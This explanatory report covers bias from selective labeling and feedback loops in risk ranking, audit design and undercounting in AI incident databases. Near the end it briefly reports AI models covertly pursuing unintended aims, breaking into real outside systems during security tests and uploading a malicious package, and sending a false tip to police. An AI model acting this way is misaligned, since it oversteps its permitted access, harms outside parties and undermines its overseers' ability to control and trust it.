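A fair test under drift must give the model only the information available on the day of each decision. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) sets a decision time for each flaw and excludes any evidence that appeared later. *ThreatLens* (2026) ranks flaws week by week and also removes from the test any flaw that appeared in the training period, because a model could otherwise do well by memorizing particular flaws.

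A model should learn only from labels that existed before its test period. If a case from January was labeled in April, a model tested in February shouldn't have learned from that label. Dates can also be unreliable. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that researchers often don't know when a piece of malware was created. An old program found late may look new.

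### Withholding doubtful predictions

Conformal methods compare a new case with past ones to decide whether the model's prediction is trustworthy. Suppose a model calls an app harmless. Developers measure how unusual the app is for a harmless one, and do the same for n harmless apps that they held back from training. They then calculate

p = (1 + number of held-back apps at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

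If 2 of 99 held-back harmless apps are at least as unusual as a new app, the new app's p-value is 3%, counting the new app itself. A low p-value means the app doesn't fit well among the harmless ones. If it doesn't fit among the malicious ones either, the system can withhold its prediction and send the app to a person. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes Transcend and Transcendent, which withhold low-confidence predictions as malware changes.

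The method usually guarantees that a harmless app will have a p of 5% or less at most about 5% of the time. This holds only if new apps resemble a random draw from the same population as the held-back ones, so drift breaks the guarantee. The method is then more useful as an alarm than as a source of exact probabilities. Even without drift, a 5% cutoff could flag up to 500 of 10,000 harmless apps a day, more than the 80 that people can review. Malware that closely imitates harmless apps will have a high p, so the alarm is weakest for low-signal threats.

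A variation is to train a second model to flag cases where the first is unreliable. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives examples in which this may work better than retraining the first model. In one, the link between features and outcomes stays the same, but more of the new cases are of a kind whose outcomes are hard to predict. Retraining can't make those cases predictable, but flagging them could help staff decide which ones to examine.

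### Audits that respond to surprise

Examining a few cases on purpose can shorten the label delay. In the fraud example, suppose staff examine 25 randomly chosen cases with the warning sign each month and can tell at once whether each is fraudulent. They investigate further if they find three or more frauds. If the true rate is still 2%, they will do so by chance in about 1.3% of months. If the rate has risen to 20%, they have about a 90% chance of noticing in the first month.

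They could then examine another 100 cases. If the 125 examinations turned up 25 frauds and the old score counted as much as 100 cases, the new score would be 12%. The ordinary process would have reached only 4.3% by the end of the form's life. Monitoring 20 signs this way would take 500 examinations a month and cause a false alarm about once every four months.

Staff can label fewer cases by labeling only those where a label could change a decision. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on image classifiers in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* Their system chooses among several versions of a model, labels images on which the versions disagree, and stops when more labels couldn't change the choice. On one set of distorted images, it was about as accurate as a method that used eleven times as many labels. It also periodically checks whether old evidence still applies.

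The same work includes a warning about biased samples. Suppose a new model is 2 percentage points more accurate than the old one, but staff label mainly cases that the old model ranked highly. This shifts the comparison 3 points toward the old model. If the difference between the models on a single case has a standard deviation of 50 points, staff will wrongly keep the old model 58% of the time after 100 labels and 84% of the time after 2,500. With a random sample, the figures would be 34% and 2%. Some audits should therefore be random, even if targeted ones find more threats.

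Random audits work much less well when staff don't know of any sign to monitor for a new form. If 50 of 10,000 cases a month involve such a form, examining 25 random cases a month will find one about every eight months. A form that changes every six months would often change before staff found a case.

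## What happens when the ranking decides which threats are recorded?

Random audits also protect against a feedback loop that can arise even when the threat never changes. When staff examine only the cases at the top of a list, those examinations produce most of the new labels used to train the next version of the model. Any incidents they find raise the scores of similar cases. Low-scoring cases are not inspected, so nothing enters the record that could raise their scores.

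Selective labels can distort a score in either direction. Suppose 100 elevators look identical to a model and 12 of them have a fault. An inspector visits the 20 that sound odd and finds 8 faults, which leaves 4 among the other 80. A model trained only on the inspected elevators will give all 100 a score of 40%, well above the true rate of 12%. If the city's files list the uninspected elevators as sound, a model trained on all 100 records will give a score of 8%, which is too low.

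The distortion comes from the odd sound, which guided the inspector but isn't among the model's features. If the inspector had picked 20 of the 100 elevators at random, their fault rate would, on average, have matched that of all 100. So when staff choose cases only by the model's score, the labels are fair for the kinds of case they examine, but they have no labels for the other kinds.

### Patrols that follow their own records

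*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models the feedback loop in software that uses recorded crime to decide where police should patrol. The model is an urn with balls of two colors, one for each of two neighborhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the neighborhood of that color. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same color. A neighborhood's share of the balls is therefore both its share of recorded crime and its chance of getting the next patrol.

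Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime each day, whichever neighborhood it visits. The split between the two colors of balls then settles at a random value that depends on early luck, even though it should be even. This value follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each color. With one ball of each color at the start, every final split is equally likely. With ten of each, there is still a 37% chance that one of the neighborhoods will end up with more than 60% of the patrols.

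If the rates differ at all, the neighborhood with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. With rates of 11% and 10%, and ten balls each at the start, its share would typically take about 13,000 patrols to rise from 50% to 60%, and trillions to reach 90%. With rates of 20% and 10%, it would reach 90% after about 4,800 patrols, or about three months for a department with 50 patrols a day. Early luck is therefore a bigger danger than runaway growth when neighborhoods are similar, but the reverse is true when they differ a lot.

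Sending every patrol to the neighborhood with the 11% rate is the best choice if the police want to discover as many crimes as possible and patrols don't change the crime rates. But it is a mistake to read the balls as a measure of crime, since the other neighborhood has almost none of them despite having nearly half of the total crime. Dividing each neighborhood's recorded crimes by its patrols would give the correct rates of 11% and 10%.

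Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some discoveries. When police find a crime, the model adds a ball for that neighborhood only with a probability equal to the other neighborhood's share of the balls. If one neighborhood has 80% of the balls, it gets 80% of the patrols but only 20% of its discoveries count, while the other gets 20% of the patrols and 80% of its discoveries count. Multiplying the two percentages gives the same result for both neighborhoods, so new balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates, and the split settles at 52% to 48%.

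They also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, starting with 609 balls for one and 379 for the other, so the first area had 61.6% of the balls when its correct share was 56.7%. Because the first area had more crime, the ordinary urn tends to push its share higher, while the corrected urn brings it back toward 56.7%.

Crimes that residents report add balls regardless of where the police are, which weakens the loop but, as Ensign and colleagues show, doesn't remove it. In the example with rates of 11% and 10%, if residents report a tenth as many crimes as a daily patrol would discover, the first neighborhood's share settles at about 63% instead of 100%. If they report as many as a daily patrol would discover, it settles at about 54%, close to the correct 52%.

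### First impressions that nobody corrects

Dividing incidents by inspections removes the counting error, but staff still have to decide when to stop inspecting a hazard that looks harmless. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call what can go wrong the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, uses restaurants as an example. People who underrate a restaurant don't go back, so they don't discover their mistake as they would if they had overrated it.

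Suppose staff try out a new warning sign on 20 cases and abandon it if they find no threats. If the sign indicates a 30% chance of a threat, they will abandon it less than 0.1% of the time. At 10% they will abandon it 12% of the time, and at 2%, 67% of the time. Their estimate of the chance then stays at zero, because nobody collects the evidence that would correct it. This mainly affects rare and low-signal threats, and the loss is serious if a threat with a 2% chance would do enough harm to deserve a high rank.

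Denrell and March find that learning from success is biased against risky and novel options. Slower learning reduces the bias, but it also means persisting longer with options that really are poor. If staff in the example waited for 150 empty inspections before abandoning a sign, they would drop the 2% sign only about 5% of the time, but they would also carry out 150 inspections for every worthless sign.

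The effect can occur even if staff never abandon anything completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The outcomes are normally distributed with a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is below zero 59% of the time.

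The reason is that good first impressions get diluted more than bad ones. If the first two outcomes average +1, ten more will on average bring that down to 1/6. If they average −1, one more will on average bring that up only to −2/3. In this example the bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcomes, so it is largest for options with the noisiest results. The bias disappears as staff collect more samples, but they collect none from a hazard they have stopped inspecting.

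Occasionally choosing cases at random doesn't by itself remove the bias from the averages. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It* (2017) finds the same downward bias under four common rules for choosing what to sample next, including one that chooses at random a tenth of the time. Staff therefore need to account for how each case was selected rather than just average all their results.

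Shrinking each estimate toward the average for similar signs also helps, because a run of empty inspections then can't push it to zero. Denrell proves that such estimates are right on average across many options. But if staff sample promising options more often, most estimates end up below the starting assumption, balanced by a minority of high ones. A shrunken score may also be too low to prompt more inspections.

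### Why checking the flagged cases isn't enough

An organization may not notice any of this if it judges its model only by the cases the model flagged. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows this problem in a study of pay, not risk. A language model flagged which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. It missed 55% of the remote jobs but wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others, so anyone who checked only a sample of flagged postings would have found it very precise and not seen the jobs it missed.

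The model tended to catch jobs that mentioned remote work at the top of a short posting and to miss those that mentioned it once in a long one. Long postings were usually for better-paid jobs, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too low. When Farahat replaced the misses with an equal number of random misses, about two-thirds of that error went away.

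A single mention in a long document is a weak signal, so the missed postings resemble low-signal threats. They also happened to matter more for the result. Risk data may not show the same pattern, but checking flagged cases couldn't rule it out.

Finding misses takes more work than finding false alarms because the unflagged group is much larger. In the LinkedIn data, only about one unflagged posting in 13 was remote. Farahat recommends dividing the cases into groups, sampling flagged and unflagged cases from each, and checking the most cases where misses are likely. The people checking shouldn't know the outcome the study is trying to explain. A single mistake in such an audit can have a large effect on the results, since one posting checked in the largest unflagged group could represent 300.

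### What hidden outcomes leave open

If nobody checks the unflagged cases, more of the usual data may not even show which of two models is better. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) proves this for tail risk, a model's average loss over its worst cases.

Suppose staff know the outcomes of 25% of cases, half of which were harmful, and no feature distinguishes one case from another. One model calls every case harmless, and a rival calls every case harmful. Each is wrong on half of the known cases, so their records look the same. Count an error as a loss of 1 and take the average over the worst half of all cases:

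| Model | Tail risk if all hidden cases are harmless | Tail risk if all hidden cases are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Calls everything harmless | 0.25 | 1 |
| Calls everything harmful | 1 | 0.25 |

If the hidden cases are all harmless, the first model is wrong on 12.5% of cases and the rival on 87.5%. In the half of cases where each model does worst, their error rates are 25% and 100%. If the hidden cases are all harmful, the two models' error rates swap. The known outcomes are the same in both scenarios, so collecting more of them can't show which model is better.

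Both of those possibilities are extreme, and an analyst may have reason to think that hidden cases aren't so different from known ones. Mansouri expresses this with a sensitivity limit, Γ, which requires the odds of harm for hidden cases to be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for known cases with the same features. The odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A Γ of 1 means that hidden cases are as likely to be harmful as known ones with the same features. If 50% of the known cases are harmful, a Γ of 2 allows between 33% and 67% of the hidden ones to be harmful.

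The records can't supply the right value of Γ. In the elevator example, 40% of the inspected elevators had a fault, so a Γ of 2 would put the rate for the others between 25% and 57%. Their true rate was 5%, which falls within the range only if Γ is about 13 or more. The method also doesn't help with a hazard that has no recorded cases. If none of the known cases is harmful, the odds of harm among them are zero, and so is any multiple of those odds, so the limit would rule out hidden harm entirely. Mansouri warns that such apparent certainty needs scrutiny when it comes from a fitted model.

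Given a value of Γ, the method calculates the range of tail risks consistent with the records. In a simulation with Γ at 2, this range, including a margin for sampling error, narrowed from a width of 0.61 with 1,000 records to 0.15 with 100,000. But about 0.09 of the width came from the hidden outcomes and would remain even with unlimited records.

The problem can change how models compare on real loan data. Mansouri could use 390,644 applications that the lender LendingClub received in 2012, of which 53,367 became loans with known outcomes. Among those loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest tail risk of three models. Among all applicants, it had the highest estimated tail risk, even assuming that hidden outcomes were like known ones. But the estimate is shaky because none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below the lender's minimum got a loan, so the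 model had to extrapolate to them.

Mansouri therefore ran a more controlled test, hiding about 55% of the known loan outcomes in 20 ways. In each version, loans with the same features had three times the odds of default if their outcome was hidden. With Γ correctly set to 3, the method could rank the models in only 37 of 120 comparisons, but it got all 37 right. With Γ set to 1, it ranked them in all 120 and got 16 wrong.

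Recovering some hidden outcomes narrows the range, and how much it narrows depends on which outcomes are recovered. The loss in this test was the squared difference between the score and the outcome. A loan with a 50% score has a loss of 0.25 whether or not the borrower defaults, so learning its outcome doesn't reduce uncertainty about the model's tail risk. A loan with a 10% score has a loss of 0.01 if the borrower repays and 0.81 if the borrower defaults. Mansouri's rule starts with the loans where the outcome would most affect large losses and the sensitivity limit leaves the most uncertainty, adjusted for the cost of recovering the outcome. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes by this rule removed a median 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% for random recovery.

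That comparison understates the value of a random sample. The calculation keeps the original range for every outcome that stays hidden, so it doesn't use the random labels to estimate the rest. Recovering 16% of the hidden outcomes at random would yield about 4,700 labels, enough to estimate the default rate among all the hidden loans to within about a percentage point. Mansouri notes that audits with known randomization can establish more. The targeted rule is most useful when staff can't sample at random, and its main lesson is that they should check some cases the model rates as safe with high confidence.

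Low tail risk also doesn't make a model useful for setting priorities. A model that scores every loan at 50% can't rank them, yet its tail risk is exactly 0.25, far below the fitted models' 0.66 to 0.80 on the issued loans.

### Weighting cases by their chance of inspection

Random inspections can correct a selective record even if some cases are much more likely to be chosen than others. Suppose a model scores 100 cases high, 40 of them threats, and 900 cases low, 50 of them threats. Staff randomly select 50 high-scoring cases and 18 low-scoring ones to examine. On average, they find 20 threats in the first group and one in the second.

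The raw results suggest that 21 of 68 cases, or 31%, are threats. They also make it look as if nearly all the threats have high scores. Inverse-probability weighting corrects both errors by counting each examined case as 1 divided by its chance of examination. A high-scoring case had a 1 in 2 chance, so it counts as 2 cases. A low-scoring case had a 1 in 50 chance, so it counts as 50. The estimate is

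20 × 2 + 1 × 50 = 90 threats

which is the true number, or 9% of the 1,000 cases. Ensign and colleagues' correction to the urn follows the same principle, except that it discards records from places that police visit often, while this method gives extra weight to records from places they seldom visit.

The estimate is right on average but can be far off in a given month. About 35% of the time, staff would find no threats among the 18 low-scoring cases, and the estimate would be about 40. About a quarter of the time, they would find two or more, and the estimate would be about 140 or higher. Examining 90 low-scoring cases instead, with each counting as 10, would reduce the typical error from about 48 threats to about 21.

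The method requires every case to have some chance of being examined, and staff have to know that chance. If they never examine low-scoring cases, those cases' weight would be 1 divided by zero. An inspector who follows a hunch about a strange noise can't say what chance the other elevators had. Even a selection rule with some randomness may not be random enough. In a test on US census data, Henderson and colleagues tried a rule that adds random variation to each prediction and then picks the highest. Over 1,000 simulated draws, about 75% of the cases had an estimated selection probability of zero.

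Staff can reduce the noise by also using the model's scores. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study managers who compare customer-service systems using cheap quality ratings from a language model and a few expensive human audits. They prove that if the audits go to cases that look doubtful, the average of the audited cases can remain wrong however many audits there are. Their method starts with the average rating over all cases and uses weighted audits to estimate how far off the ratings are. In a test on classifying support tickets, it picked the right model in all 40 trials and cut audit costs by 90%.

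### Nine years of simulated tax audits

The best evidence on what is lost through such corrections comes from tax audits. Henderson and colleagues used the Internal Revenue Service's random audits from 2006 to 2014, which cover about 13,000 to 16,000 returns a year. Because the outcome of every audit is known, they could replay the nine years under different selection rules and see what the audits chosen under each rule would have found.

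In each simulated year, a rule could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, used 500 features of each return to predict how much tax an audit would recover. Audit results arrived a year late, so every rule chose its first two years of audits at random. At the end of each year, each rule also had to estimate average misreporting among all taxpayers. Henderson and colleagues ran each rule 20 times, each time on a different random 80% of the returns.

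The simplest rule, greedy selection, always audits the returns with the highest predictions. The proposed method, adaptive bin sampling, combines greedy selection with random audits. In the version that earned the most, 80% of the budget goes to the returns with the highest predictions. The method then sorts the remaining returns into bins by predicted risk and picks returns at random within a bin. Riskier bins have a higher chance of selection, but every bin has some minimum chance. Inverse-probability weighting works because each return's chance of an audit is known.

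| Selection rule | Revenue over nine years | Average error in the estimate of misreporting | Typical error in a single estimate | Audits that found nothing to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with an uncertainty bonus | $42.4M | 15.3% | 20.9% | 38.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| 90% greedy, 10% random | $41.3M | 6.1% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
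| All random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

Estimates that are too high and too low cancel out in the average error, while the typical error counts every miss. The revenue figures for the top four rules are too close to separate statistically. Adaptive bin sampling therefore removed nearly all the bias with little or no loss of revenue.

Adaptive bin sampling was less accurate, however. Its estimates typically missed by 34% in a single year, compared with 21.5% for greedy selection and 10.5% for the mixture of greedy and random audits. The mixture did best because its model used audits from every year, whereas adaptive bin sampling used only the current year's. Henderson and colleagues still consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public agencies, some of which have had to follow federal rules that require unbiased ones. An organization without such a rule would probably do better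 with the mixture, as long as it keeps checking the model's estimate against random cases.

Greedy selection earned as much as any other rule, so the study found no sign that the loop damaged the ranking itself. Several things may have protected the ranking. It started with 1,200 labels from two years of random selection. The returns also changed from year to year, and the predictions were noisy enough that greedy selection often picked returns with little to recover, which amounted to accidental exploration. Henderson and colleagues warn that these protections might not be enough with more taxpayers and a larger budget.

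The tax agency already avoids the loop in one of its main selection models by training it only on random audits. But when Henderson and colleagues trained their own model only on the agency's random audits, it brought in $1.3 million to $6.2 million less than when they also included the targeted ones. Records from targeted audits contain useful information about where the money is, so discarding them is wasteful if staff can correct for how they chose the cases.

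All these results assume that the random audits are accurate. Henderson and colleagues note that the audits may not accurately measure misreporting by people with very high incomes. If auditors can't find what someone has hidden, it won't be recorded, however the returns are chosen or weighted.

### Why the uncertainty bonus didn't pay

The bonus rule in the table is the one that sent more audits to high earners without bringing in more money. It ranks each return by

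average prediction + Z × variance of the predictions across the trees

where Z sets the size of the bonus. The idea is that the trees disagree about unfamiliar returns, so auditing those returns should teach the model something and break the loop.

The likely explanation is that the trees also disagree when outcomes are inherently variable. High earners' misreporting varies widely, and each tree bases its prediction on a limited number of similar returns. Suppose a group of taxpayers owes an extra $20,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $40,000. After 1,600 audits, the standard error of the group's average is only $1,000, so there is little left to learn about that average. Individual returns remain just as unpredictable, though, and a bonus that responds to this variation will keep directing auditors to the group.

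Henderson and colleagues offer other possible reasons for the disagreement, including a shortage of data on high earners and a lack of useful features. More audits could help with the first problem but not the second, and the bonus doesn't distinguish between them. A better bonus would depend on how uncertain the group's average is, because that uncertainty shrinks as audits accumulate.

Bonuses can work where outcomes are less noisy. In the test on census data, where the task was to find people with high incomes, the rule with a bonus earned the most. An organization could reasonably try a bonus, but it should check whether the extra inspections change later scores.

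### What random audits cost the people inspected

Random audits examine more people who have nothing to correct. With 600 audits a year, all-random selection would audit about 319 such people, compared with 219 under greedy selection. Random audits can also be more burdensome for each person, because the tax agency checks the return almost line by line, whereas its targeted audits concentrate on specific issues. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that audits that find nothing can make people less compliant later. They also note that the agency has reduced its random sample and faces pressure to cut it further.

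A small random share has a much smaller downside. Compared with greedy selection, the mixture with 10% random audits would examine only 11 more people a year who had nothing to correct, about 230 in total, and it cut the average error from 16.4% to 6.1%. Random audits may also discourage cheating, but the study didn't model this, and the evidence on how well audits deter evasion is mixed.

How much random checking is justified depends on how much each check burdens the person subject to it. An elevator inspection may take an hour of a building manager's time, so a city can reasonably choose a fair number of its visits at random. A police search is much more intrusive, and a department would need a much stronger reason to search people at random just to improve its data.

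## Do AI incident databases miss some harms more than others?

The public record of AI harms contains only those that somebody noticed and made known. Selective labels are harder to correct here than in elevator inspection, where a city knows where all the elevators are and can inspect some at random. Nobody has a list of the occasions on which an AI system might have harmed someone, so there is no random sample to compare the public record with.

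The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, takes submissions from the public, mostly news articles, and human editors group them into incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gets clusters of news articles from a commercial service and uses language models to classify which clusters describe an AI incident. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label each AIID incident by type and severity of harm, based on AIID's reports, and adds no incidents of its own.

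Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in AIID and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). The monitor also listed 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel with six filters. The table follows their account but divides some steps differently and adds the language model's labeling at the end.

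| Step | What has to happen | Harms likely to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone sees that something is wrong | Slow harms and harms spread thinly over many people |
| Attribution | Someone traces the harm to an AI system | Scams made with unknown tools, decisions by hidden scoring systems |
| Disclosure | Someone who knows about it speaks up | Private conversations, failures inside a company |
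| News | A journalist covers it | Technical or undramatic harms, harms outside English-speaking countries |
| Collection | A contributor submits the article, or software picks it up | Stories in places that contributors don't read |
| Editing | The story fits the definition of an incident | Patterns of harm with no distinct event |
| Labeling | A language model assigns a category | None, but a wrong label makes a harm hard to find |

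Losses multiply across the filters a case must pass to enter the database. If one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each of six filters and another has a 50% chance, about 26% of cases of the first kind and fewer than 2% of the second will enter. With 1,000 cases of each, the database would contain about 262 of the first kind and 16 of the second, and a model trained on it would treat the first as about 17 times as common.

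News-based incident records can give too much weight to a rare, dramatic harm and too little to a common, low-signal one. A US chatbot that produces one shocking answer may go viral and enter the record within days. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes. It may harm thousands of people, but none of them can afford to pursue the matter, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

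*Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that covertly pursue aims their users didn't intend. Such incidents tend to be technical and rarely kill anyone, so news outlets are unlikely to cover many of them.

Slow harms are also hard to divide into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use, and the harm to families had no obvious end, since many children went into foster care. AIID's editors also had to choose between one entry for the scandal and one for each family.

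The editors do include some harms to society as a whole. One entry concerns evidence that YouTube recommended more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. But it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, and Paeth and colleagues consider such cases perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare.

A slow harm may be recorded as an incident only when it ends in a crisis. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot character. They note that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. If a child became just as dependent on a chatbot but had no crisis, journalists would probably have nothing to report.

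Coverage also depends on who submits the stories. Of the 5,866 submissions AIID had received, 84% came from 123 named contributors. Most had come across an article and sent it in, though some used keyword alerts or machine translation to search more widely.

The OECD's automatic collection avoids this dependence on a few readers, but it processes news in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later may be recorded as a separate incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. A database can therefore count a well-covered harm many times while missing others.

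Labeling comes last, so it can't restore anything lost in earlier steps. MIT reports that its language model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but MIT still advises users to treat patterns in the data as indicative. The model could also agree well with experts on average but poorly on an unusual type of harm.

### Incidents that only the company can see

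Companies are often in the best position to record AI failures, but they have a reason not to. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that a frank written account of a harm could become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor, who founded AIID, says many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without the word "harm." *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyze such records while they stay internal.

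Companies seem to add little to the public record. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 AIID incidents and found only 48 with a report tagged as an official response. The share is low partly because the editors began tagging responses in 2023, so older incidents had less chance of getting a tag. Even among newer incidents, only 5.8% had one.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC, into 9,001 incidents. They matched 1,901 of these to US securities filings by the companies involved. The companies themselves had reported 33 of those 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

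More often, a filing included a warning about the general type of risk. These warnings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, erred or came under attack, but only 2% of incidents that harmed society more broadly, for example through disinformation. This is unsurprising, because filings are written for investors rather than the public. Adding them to a news-based record would therefore do little to capture the diffuse harms that the news also tends to miss.

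Some disclosures from 2026 show the kind of incident that can stay out of sight. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

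In a separate case that July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times, the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

The package was public and the police had the tip, but outsiders had little way of knowing that an AI model was responsible, so they could hardly have recorded these events as AI incidents. The information needed to trace them to a model was in Anthropic's logs, and even Anthropic took about two months to find and report the false tip.

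Such disclosures can also mislead a model that ranks companies by their recorded incidents. A company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly points out that published figures, such as the number of accounts a company has banned, partly reflect how much the company spends on detection.

### Comparing the record with other lists

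*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares recorded incidents with the harms that developers and researchers expected, which can reveal gaps in the records. For developers' views, it uses 461,181 model cards, which are documents that describe AI models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from these cards. For researchers' views, it uses the MIT Risk Repository, a list of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. It sorts both sets of risks into the same categories as 869 incidents from AIID.

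| Type of risk or harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' list | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Bias, toxic content and system failures accounted for about 81% of the developers' mentions and 51% of recorded incidents.

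Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts have a blind spot for fraud and manipulation. They don't fault the researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm, because such harms develop slowly and are less likely to make the news. That explanation is plausible, but the percentages can't confirm it. A risk's share of a list of published ideas isn't a forecast of how often it will happen, and researchers may list many distinct socioeconomic risks that are all uncommon. The developers' figures are also weak evidence, because 96% of the risk sections in model cards were exact copies of others.

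Uneven reporting could still explain a gap this large. If journalists covered half of all malicious uses and a tenth of all socioeconomic harms, shares of 22% and 4% in the database would correspond to about equal numbers of real cases.

One comparison is consistent with incident databases missing hidden harms. Leaks of private information and attacks on AI systems each made up 6% of the researchers' list, but leaks made up 7% of recorded incidents and attacks only 1%. A leak has victims who may complain, whereas the owner of a compromised system may not notice the attack or may prefer not to publicize it. But attacks on AI systems could also have been rare before 2025.

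Harms can be hard to find even when a database contains them. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harms to workers in two of the databases. Filtering the OECD's monitor by affected group returned 600 US incidents involving workers between January 2023 and August 2024. About 35% were threats of future harm, compared with 25% in the monitor as a whole.

AIID had no such filter, so Ledford searched the reports on its 721 incidents for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace." The searches returned 126 incidents, of which 57 concerned harm to workers. All six incidents found with "scheduling" were relevant, compared with 11 of the 33 found with "compensation." The searches would have missed any incident whose reports contained none of the seven terms.

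The two searches covered different periods and places, and Ledford excluded speculative harms from the AIID set but not from the OECD's, so the totals of 600 and 57 don't show that AIID misses nine-tenths of labor harms. The study is better evidence about how incidents are labeled than about how many are missing. If a database doesn't record that an incident affected workers, a model can't easily learn what such incidents have in common.

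### Why a rising count may reflect attention

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose the number of uses doubles, each use becomes 25% less likely to cause harm, and the share of harms that get recorded also doubles. The number of recorded harms then triples, although each use is safer and the actual number of harms has risen by only half.

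*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that AIID's count grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Daniel Atherton, an editor at AIID, told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny.

Reduced media coverage can also lower incident counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine, and suggests that growing under-reporting probably outweighs the effect of greater interest in AI. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination decreased in 2025, while malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. The decrease could mean that there was less harm, or that editors no longer considered such stories news.

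The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) examines these shifts by grouping the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage over time. Some shares increased, some rose and fell intermittently, and others declined. A declining share doesn't necessarily mean fewer reports. If a theme goes from 100 of 1,000 reports to 150 of 3,000, its share halves while its count rises by 50%. The shares are useful for tracking media attention, but they are weak evidence of which harms have become more common.

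Measuring harm separately from media attention requires a source other than the news. Mengesha and colleagues attempted this for US conversations in which people sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. AIID had two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025, but three of the twelve were reports of safety tests and three were general stories, leaving six individual cases. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had also reported how often its models responded badly in tests. For a wider view, Mengesha and colleagues extended these figures to all chatbots.

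| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

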